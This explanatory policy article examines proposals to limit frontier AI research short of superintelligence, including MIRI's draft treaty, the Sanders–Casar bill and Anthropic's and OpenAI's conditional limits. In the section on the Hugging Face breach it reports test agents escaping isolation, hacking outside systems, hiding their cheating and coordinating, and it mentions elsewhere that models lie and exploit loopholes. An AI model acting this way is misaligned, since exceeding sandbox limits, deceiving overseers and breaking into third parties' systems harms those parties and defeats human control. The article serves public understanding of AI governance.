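# Can Governments Hold Private Labs to Limits on AI Research Short of Superintelligence?

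## What would be restricted, and what would make it a real constraint

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Many of these labs say they aim to build AI that surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Some researchers, some members of the US Congress and some of the labs' own employees want governments to stop that work before it succeeds, while others would allow it only under conditions. Either policy needs a legal restriction that takes effect before AI reaches superintelligence, and it needs companies with a great deal of money and computing hardware to obey.

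### Superintelligence, human-level AI and "super intelligence"

Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, performs about as well as people across all cognitive domains. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, and they expect human-level AI to come first. They think the interval could be short because human-level systems could take over AI research and produce far stronger successors within months or a few years.

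"Short of superintelligence" covers everything from a simple chatbot to a machine that matches a good scientist in every field. A ban on superintelligence alone would still permit that last machine, the one most likely to build a superintelligence. Legislators also use the term more loosely than researchers do. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, and they apply the term to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

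The US administration has given the term a third meaning. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order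 gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. For now, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, it changes federal vocabulary but not the scope of existing law.

The official documents with "super intelligence" in their titles do not concern a ceiling on AI. One is an accord with AI companies that the White House unveiled together with the executive order. At the unveiling, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Another is the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose purpose is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

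The two vocabularies now appear side by side, as in a November article by the US broadcaster VOA. There, "SI" covers the software that armies use to make decisions faster, and a few paragraphs later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warns of losing control to a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Trump's promise to "only encourage superintelligence" is also easy to misread, because his government uses the word to mean AI in general.

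### How AI becomes more capable

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well and solves the problems its developers set. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums and multiplications that the chips perform, and call the total training compute. A common approximation is

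C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Scher and colleagues list about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which they counted as near the frontier in 2025. More parameters and more data generally give a more capable model, which is why labs buy chips in such quantities.

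Better training methods have the same effect as more chips. If researchers find a way to reach a given result with half the compute, a lab can do twice as much with the same hardware, and three such halvings are equivalent to having eight times the hardware. This algorithmic progress weakens any limit set as a fixed number of operations. Scher and colleagues, who propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, concede that by the time their agreement took effect, a model trained at that cap would be more capable than one trained with the same compute today, "potentially much more".

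Capability also depends on inference, the running of a model after training. Producing one token takes roughly 2 × N operations, a third of what learning from one takes. At equal efficiency, a cluster that spent three months training the model above could use it to generate about 30 trillion tokens in the next three months, three times as many as it learned from. The real figure is lower because chips run less efficiently during inference. A lab can use those tokens to let the model reason longer about one hard problem or to run thousands of copies at once. Both raise what the system achieves without a new training run, so a cap on training compute would not limit either use.

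### What a lab does before anyone outside sees a model

Most of a lab's research consists of experiments. Researchers change something, such as the data mix or the feedback method, test the change on a small model, and keep it if it still helps at larger scales. Much of algorithmic progress comes from this work, and a single experiment may need only a small fraction of the lab's hardware. The lab then uses the successful changes in a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and usually ends with reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The lab's own staff use the finished model to write code and run the next round of experiments, often well before outsiders have access. Finally, the lab releases the model by selling access to it or publishing its weights.

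Release is the easiest stage for governments to regulate because it happens in public. For example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Even if Congress made this process compulsory and gave officials a veto, a lab could still experiment, train a stronger model and use it internally for as long as it liked without triggering the requirement. A veto would put financial pressure on labs, since a lab that cannot sell its best model has less money to develop the next one. But that pressure is slow, and it weakens if investors will fund progress that customers cannot yet buy.

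The best recent evidence on internal use comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and published their report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the multiple could be from 1.3 to 3. They were confident that faster compute growth did not explain the speedup. They attributed around 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stressed how uncertain that share is.

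Anthropic's published documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times, and METR attributed the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not released. The gap is small relative to the uncertainty (the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). But it bears directly on rules about release, because Anthropic's strongest models were helping to build their successors inside the company, and an observer who looked only at public products would have underestimated the pace. The forecaster Peter Wildeford drew the same lesson for the whole industry in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

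Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

### Where the strongest systems stand in November 2026

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In METR's original series this length doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model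 than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

On 20 November METR published an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". They tested public models, so the results probably lag behind what the labs have in-house. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the models failed to design any new AI evaluations that METR's researchers judged useful, and that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing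 a research direction.

Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks of this kind greatly overstate what AI does in actual research. He uses data OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of real internal tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the doubling of pace, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Models may well be improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but slowly on the messier work around them.

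On any of these readings, the AI systems of November 2026 are below both superintelligence and full human level, since people still beat them at work that takes judgment. But they are good enough to speed up the research that produces their successors. A legal limit that applied only once AI matched people at everything would not yet have restricted any system, and it would not have prevented the acceleration at Anthropic.

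### Four tests of a realistic constraint

A limit on this work can fail in several ways, and it has to survive all of them.

A limit needs a definition that keeps its meaning as the technology changes. A cap on computing operations is easy to write into law but loses force as methods improve. A cap on ability is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to judge when a lab has reached it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. According to thezvi, she reached that view by comparing METR's findings with the policy's wording. A regulator would have to make the same kind of judgment, over the lab's objections and perhaps in court.

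Somebody must also be able to detect a breach. Scher and colleagues consider frontier training practical to monitor because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But an improvement in method can be a few lines of code, which is harder to detect.

Then there are the labs' incentives. A lab does better by complying only if what it would gain from a breach, G, is smaller than the penalty, L, multiplied by the probability p that the authorities find out:

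G < p × L

If a lab has a one in ten chance of being penalized for breaking a limit, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain to deter it. The Sanders–Casar bill sets very high penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but they do little if the chance of being penalized is close to zero. The comparison also has to include the option of moving the work to a country without the limit. The gain depends on what competitors do, too, because a lab that would willingly stop alongside its rivals may break the rule if it expects them to break it first.

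Finally, governments have to adopt the limit and then keep it. A frightening incident might get a law through a legislature, but once the fear faded, the law would still have to survive the next election and the growing commercial value of the research just beyond the limit.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what governments should attempt. Some, including Scher and colleagues, would halt development well short of superintelligence, before AI can automate AI research, until someone can show how to go further safely. Others would let labs proceed to more capable models only on conditions, such as passing tests, obtaining approval or waiting a fixed period. A third group, which includes the Trump administration, would leave research unrestricted and use existing law against harmful uses. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised "permissionless innovation"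 at the UN Security Council in September, MeriTalk reported.

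## The case for stopping well short of superintelligence

Supporters of an early halt argue that a government that waits until superintelligence is close will have waited too long. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this argument in the most detail, and it has four premises. First, superintelligence built with present methods may escape human control. Second, nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous model. Third, once AI can do AI research, progress may be too fast for any regulator to keep up. Fourth, after a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. If all four premises are right, governments have to set the limit at a level where models are still fairly harmless.

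### Why a superintelligence might escape control

A model's goals emerge from training, not from code its developers write, and researchers can interpret only fragments of the resulting weights. They therefore cannot set a goal directly, or be certain what the model will do in situations unlike its training. A model is misaligned if it has goals its developers did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak model, but a misaligned superintelligence could permanently take power from people, perhaps to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

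Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not about to solve this, since easier problems remain open. Users still find ways to make models answer requests that developers have tried to block. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and sometimes lie to users.

MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The case for a halt doesn't require a risk nearly that high. Scher and colleagues base it on a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25%. Scher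 and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

These percentages are opinions, though. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor will fail from the records of its pumps and valves, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. Developers have also noticed faults in current models and can work on them, and perhaps they will keep noticing such faults early enough to fix them. Scher and colleagues answer that far harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. That answer is hard to dismiss but also hard to test, because the best evidence would come from the systems they want to prevent.

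The size of the stakes does not settle the matter either. Suppose a halt would lower the probability of extinction from p to q. It is worth its cost K if

(p − q) × V > K

where V is the value of everything that extinction would destroy. Since V is enormous, cutting the probability by a single percentage point could justify a very costly halt. But q is not zero, because somebody might build a superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh that danger against the danger of dropping the agreement and building one themselves. If only the careful countries stopped, q might even exceed p, and then a huge V would count against the halt.

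### The breach of Hugging Face

Supporters cite an incident from July 2026 as evidence that labs are already losing control of systems much weaker than superintelligence. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents found a way out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand agents escaped and tried to hide their cheating. METR's independent investigation in August found that about 700 agents took part in the attack itself and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

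Senator Sanders and Representative Casar made the breach central to the announcement of their bill. The agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what had happened.

Other labs have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got into outside organizations' real systems during tests, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian health department website in June and opened non-public files, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

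These incidents are good evidence that training does not reliably keep a model within its instructions, and that a lab can be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The agents at OpenAI were pursuing an assigned task by forbidden means, and none of these accounts describes agents that resisted being switched off. Meta's model had internet access only because somebody had misconfigured the test, and better-built test environments might prevent many such cases. A supporter of the halt would answer that a more capable system will find the gaps its builders missed, and that the labs failed here even with systems still well below human level.

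In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition, urges governments to ban superintelligence now and not to wait for "another warning shot", meaning an incident that alarms people but leaves them able to act. Waiting is risky because nobody can guarantee that the next incident will be of that kind. However, a legislature cannot determine how far below superintelligence to stop from an incident at today's level of capability alone.

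### Why the limit would have to come early

A government that wanted to ban only the first dangerous training run would have to identify it in advance. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much compute a particular dangerous ability requires, and that labs find out what a model can do mainly by testing it once it exists. They recommend a low compute threshold because setting it too high could be disastrous.

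One objection to stopping this early is that progress has been fairly regular. METR's time horizons have doubled at a steady pace for years, so a regulator could let labs advance in small steps and test each new model before allowing the next. But a smooth average is a poor guide to when a particular ability will arrive, and a single invention can upset the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at once. A lab could therefore overshoot a limit, but the estimate doesn't establish how wide the safety margin has to be, and MIRI's choice of threshold remains a judgment.

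Automated AI research makes overshooting more likely. Progress now depends partly on how fast human researchers can think of improvements and test them. AI that did this work could run in many copies, and each improved model would be better at producing the next. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for this automation range from 2028 to 2033. Casar, who shares the concern, told reporters that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams.

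The speedup that METR measured at Anthropic suggests that the early part of this process has begun. A doubling of pace would matter a great deal to a regulator. The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If a legislature takes two years to revise a compute threshold, a lab can by then do with the permitted compute what once took nine times as much. If algorithmic progress ran twice as fast, the factor would be 81. This calculation is only an illustration, because METR measured performance on tasks and not algorithmic efficiency, but it explains why supporters doubt that rules can keep up.

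The evidence for a runaway loop is weaker than the evidence for a speedup, since AI at Anthropic still mostly assists human researchers. Experiments also need chips, and writing code faster does not supply more of them. The process could also stall at work that still needs human judgment. Supporters reply that a halt is justified even without proof, because nobody can rule out a runaway loop and regulators might have only months to react to one.

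The last premise is that a model is harder to control once it has been trained. A finished model is a file that people can copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. If such a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to police how models are run as well as how they are trained, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. Governments would also have to police the use of any model that can do AI research, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware.

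Somebody has to run a model to discover that it is dangerous, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this kind of testing. Governments would still face that risk if they planned to keep dangerous models on a few guarded servers or order their owners to delete them. Deletion also works only if nobody has copied the model.

This premise also creates a difficulty for MIRI, whose November 2025 draft agreement relies on stopping training while people go on using existing models. Labs now have models that measurably speed up AI research, so by MIRI's own reasoning, controls on inference may already be necessary. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They expected their agreement to suffice if governments adopted it soon, but warned that delay could undermine it.

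### Would a short pause be enough?

Some people accept that alignment is unsolved but think AI could help solve it. On this view, governments would need only a short pause once models are good enough to do alignment research, because the models could do decades of work in a few years. OpenAI has disbanded its team that aimed to use AI this way, but Anthropic's alignment researchers still pursue that aim.

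Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if labs were far more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". The first systems able to do the research may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger systems would bring more of the danger the research is meant to remove. Researchers would also have to trust the results, which requires either models that are already aligned or a way to get trustworthy work from misaligned ones, known as AI control. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely.

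Recent evidence partly supports their doubts. Models improve fastest on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, and a computer cannot easily check whether an alignment method will still work in a much stronger system. AI may therefore speed up capability research sooner than safety research. But the same weakness would also slow fully automated AI research, which would give people more time to act. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of around five years could reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. They plan for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and leaders could always end a long halt early.

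### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. It sets two main compute thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Signatories would ban any training run above the upper threshold. For a run between the two, the developer would have to submit its code, data and a compute estimate, and get approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. A new international technical body would then monitor the run and could pause it. Smaller runs would need no approval. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take six times the upper threshold, while training one with 1 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens would fall just below the lower threshold.

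The upper threshold is very low by current standards. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The draft agreement would forbid a run even a tenth the size of GPT-4's. It would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP, so labs could not simply keep improving the models they already have. Because better methods could still raise capability under these caps, it would also restrict some research. Large clusters of chips would be subject to inspection.

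MIRI thinks the halt has to be global because a pause by cautious countries only lets others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–China agreement not enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern MIRI's proposed agreement by unanimous consent. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change key thresholds for up to 30 days before needing the council's approval.

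The restrictions could stay in place for decades. Scher and colleagues don't settle the exact conditions for lifting them, but they suggest requiring a field of alignment research with many years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Further development would then take place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

These conditions may be very hard to meet. If much harder alignment problems appear only in advanced systems, researchers limited to weaker systems will struggle to show that they have solved those problems. The monitored project could provide that evidence, but the draft treats the project as part of the process for ending the halt, so someone would have to approve it before the evidence was complete. For a government that doubts this approval will ever come, agreeing to the halt means accepting something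 close to a permanent ban.

MIRI expects states to adopt these measures in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would track chips and research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would follow only after the two sides had tested ways to verify compliance, and other countries would join later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, although President Trump rejects the plan's end goal. Gradual adoption also conflicts with the urgency of the argument, because labs could keep training stronger models during the early stages.

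Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, though narrow systems would still be permitted for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The United States would lose its technological lead, companies and financial markets would bear costs, and inspections might leak sensitive information. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect, because to someone who thinks it is many decades away, the agreement would mostly mean new surveillance.

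They also concede that there is no political will for the agreement yet. MIRI hopes that public pressure, better understanding among officials or "an alarming crisis or near miss" could change this quickly.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would put part of this case into US law. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both measures.

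Sanders and Casar narrowed the ban before they introduced it. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. That wording covered AI that only equals people, and it might have covered Astra, a model OpenAI released the same day. OpenAI's president said Astra could qualify as AGI, according to Axios. The later definition requires AI to exceed people across most domains, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general ability.

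The narrower definition would permit AI that only equals people, but the bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models sometimes lie to users, so regulators who read "deceive" strictly could outlaw products already in wide use.

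The temporary pause has a clearer boundary. It applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling but low enough to include GPT-4. The pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so its length would depend on politics. A hostile Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. An administration that wanted to end it could fill the posts quickly and write weak rules.

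After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The bill would therefore place a lasting ban only on superintelligence and the listed dangerous abilities, and would license other advanced AI. MIRI, by contrast, would keep its ban on large training runs until researchers had made it safe to advance AI further.

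A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a forced dissolution that cancels the company's charter and permanently ends its business. The sponsors compare the maximum prison term of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They present the bill as a way to hold labs to their own promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make it safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

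Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill is still unlikely to pass Congress.

Even if the bill passed, it would face MIRI's objection to a pause by one country. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not wait for other countries to stop. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause on those terms. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months. Staffing a new cabinet department and writing its first rules could easily take longer.

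## The case for conditional limits: tests, approvals and waiting periods

Supporters of conditional limits share many of the fears of those who want a halt, but they would let labs keep building more capable models as long as the labs can show that their safeguards keep up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for this at the greatest length, in three essays between June and November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to give up its benefits, and believes that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

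Slowing down helps only if researchers can use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. Today's models do both, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

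MIRI's researchers expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much stronger systems. If those problems resemble the faults of current models, each small advance gives researchers something new to learn from, which a halt would not. Otherwise, labs could fix every fault they find and still be unprepared for stronger systems.

### How a gate works

A conditional limit lets a lab proceed only if it meets set conditions. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (the trigger). A lab that builds such a model has to show, for instance, that it won't help an amateur make a biological weapon. An assessor from a government agency or a licensed private firm repeats the lab's tests and examines its evidence. If the evidence falls short, an official can block the training run, the lab's own use of the model, or its release. The law also sets out how the lab may then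 proceed, perhaps by correcting the fault and reapplying, or by waiting for a fixed period.

These parts depend on each other. An assessor who cannot block anything can only publish a warning, and officials who can block without a written standard can decide as they please. The United States came close to giving officials that kind of discretion in summer 2026. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, then launched it broadly after the Trump administration approved in July. The Center for American Progress sees this as formalizing government approval of frontier releases, even though the federal process was voluntary.

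### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes regulating AI in a similar way to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Similarly, a qualified third party would test each large AI model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

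The company's accompanying framework, summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets the threshold for mandatory testing at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same number to define which models its pause would forbid. Anthropic would exempt companies that earn no more than $500 million from AI and spend no more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

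The June proposal focuses on release and does not cover a lab's internal use of its models. Amodei's September essay began to address that gap with three steps. First, labs would give embedded outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), this last step could include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought barely possible.

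On 30 November Amodei proposed giving governments power over what happens inside a lab. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and officials could block either activity. He also asks for a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could also stop the training or deployment of any model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, and somebody would still have to set the capability levels.

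### OpenAI's proposals and the employees' letter

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that his example of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he thinks time is short because AI could help find fundamental improvements in training methods as soon as 2027.

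OpenAI followed on 30 November with a statement called *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. The first is a set of evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, so it would not keep AI below superintelligence. The second is that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor their models. This could take effect before superintelligence, depending on where developers put the first threshold.

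| Proposal | Trigger | What the lab must show | Assessor | Power to block | How the lab moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Acceptable risk in four areas | Government agency or authorized private body | Government, over release | It may release the model unless the government finds the risk unacceptable |
| Amodei, September | Being a frontier AI company | That it follows its safety commitments and, later, common standards | Embedded evaluators | Left to later agreements | At a pace that labs and governments negotiate |
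| Amodei, November | New frontier training or internal use, and capability levels | Risk assessments, test results and matching safeguards | Government or licensed body, plus embedded evaluators | Government, over training, internal use and release | After a wait, which an agency can extend, before the model helps build successors |
| Pachocki, November | A shared limit based on perplexity and other measures | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Unspecified | Unspecified | Once developers reach the milestone |
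| OpenAI, November | Successive capability thresholds | Sufficient safeguards, with monitoring first | Unspecified | Unspecified | Limits change as safety techniques and human abilities improve |

Under Amodei's June and November proposals, Congress would write the duties and a regulator would apply them. Pachocki's plan depends on agreement among the labs. The second step of Amodei's September plan does too, although Amodei wants government support for it. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't name an institution to make that decision.

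The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, came before most of these plans and is much less specific, setting no trigger and giving nobody the power to block a model. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed it, including Amodei and Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. But the signatories are people who would have to work under a limit, and their request implies that the tools for enforcing one are not ready.

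### What a waiting period would do

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, a new model could not speed up work on its successor, and people would have time to study it. By contrast, the 30-day look before release described in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* does not restrict internal use.

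A 90-day wait does not delay research by 90 days, since the lab keeps working with its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research a times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it b times as fast. A wait of W days then costs about

W × (1 − a/b)

days of progress. If the old model doubles the pace and the new one triples it, a 90-day wait costs 30 days. If the new model is ten times as useful as the old one, it costs 81. The wait therefore matters most when each generation is a large improvement, which is also when a runaway loop is most likely.

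Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modeled the effect of a waiting period with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by splitting a large advance into several small ones.

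Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety and security research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He supposes that self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude, which would make the total wait 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because the older models would keep working. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four. He calls this "non-negligible" and also sees value in practising the technique.

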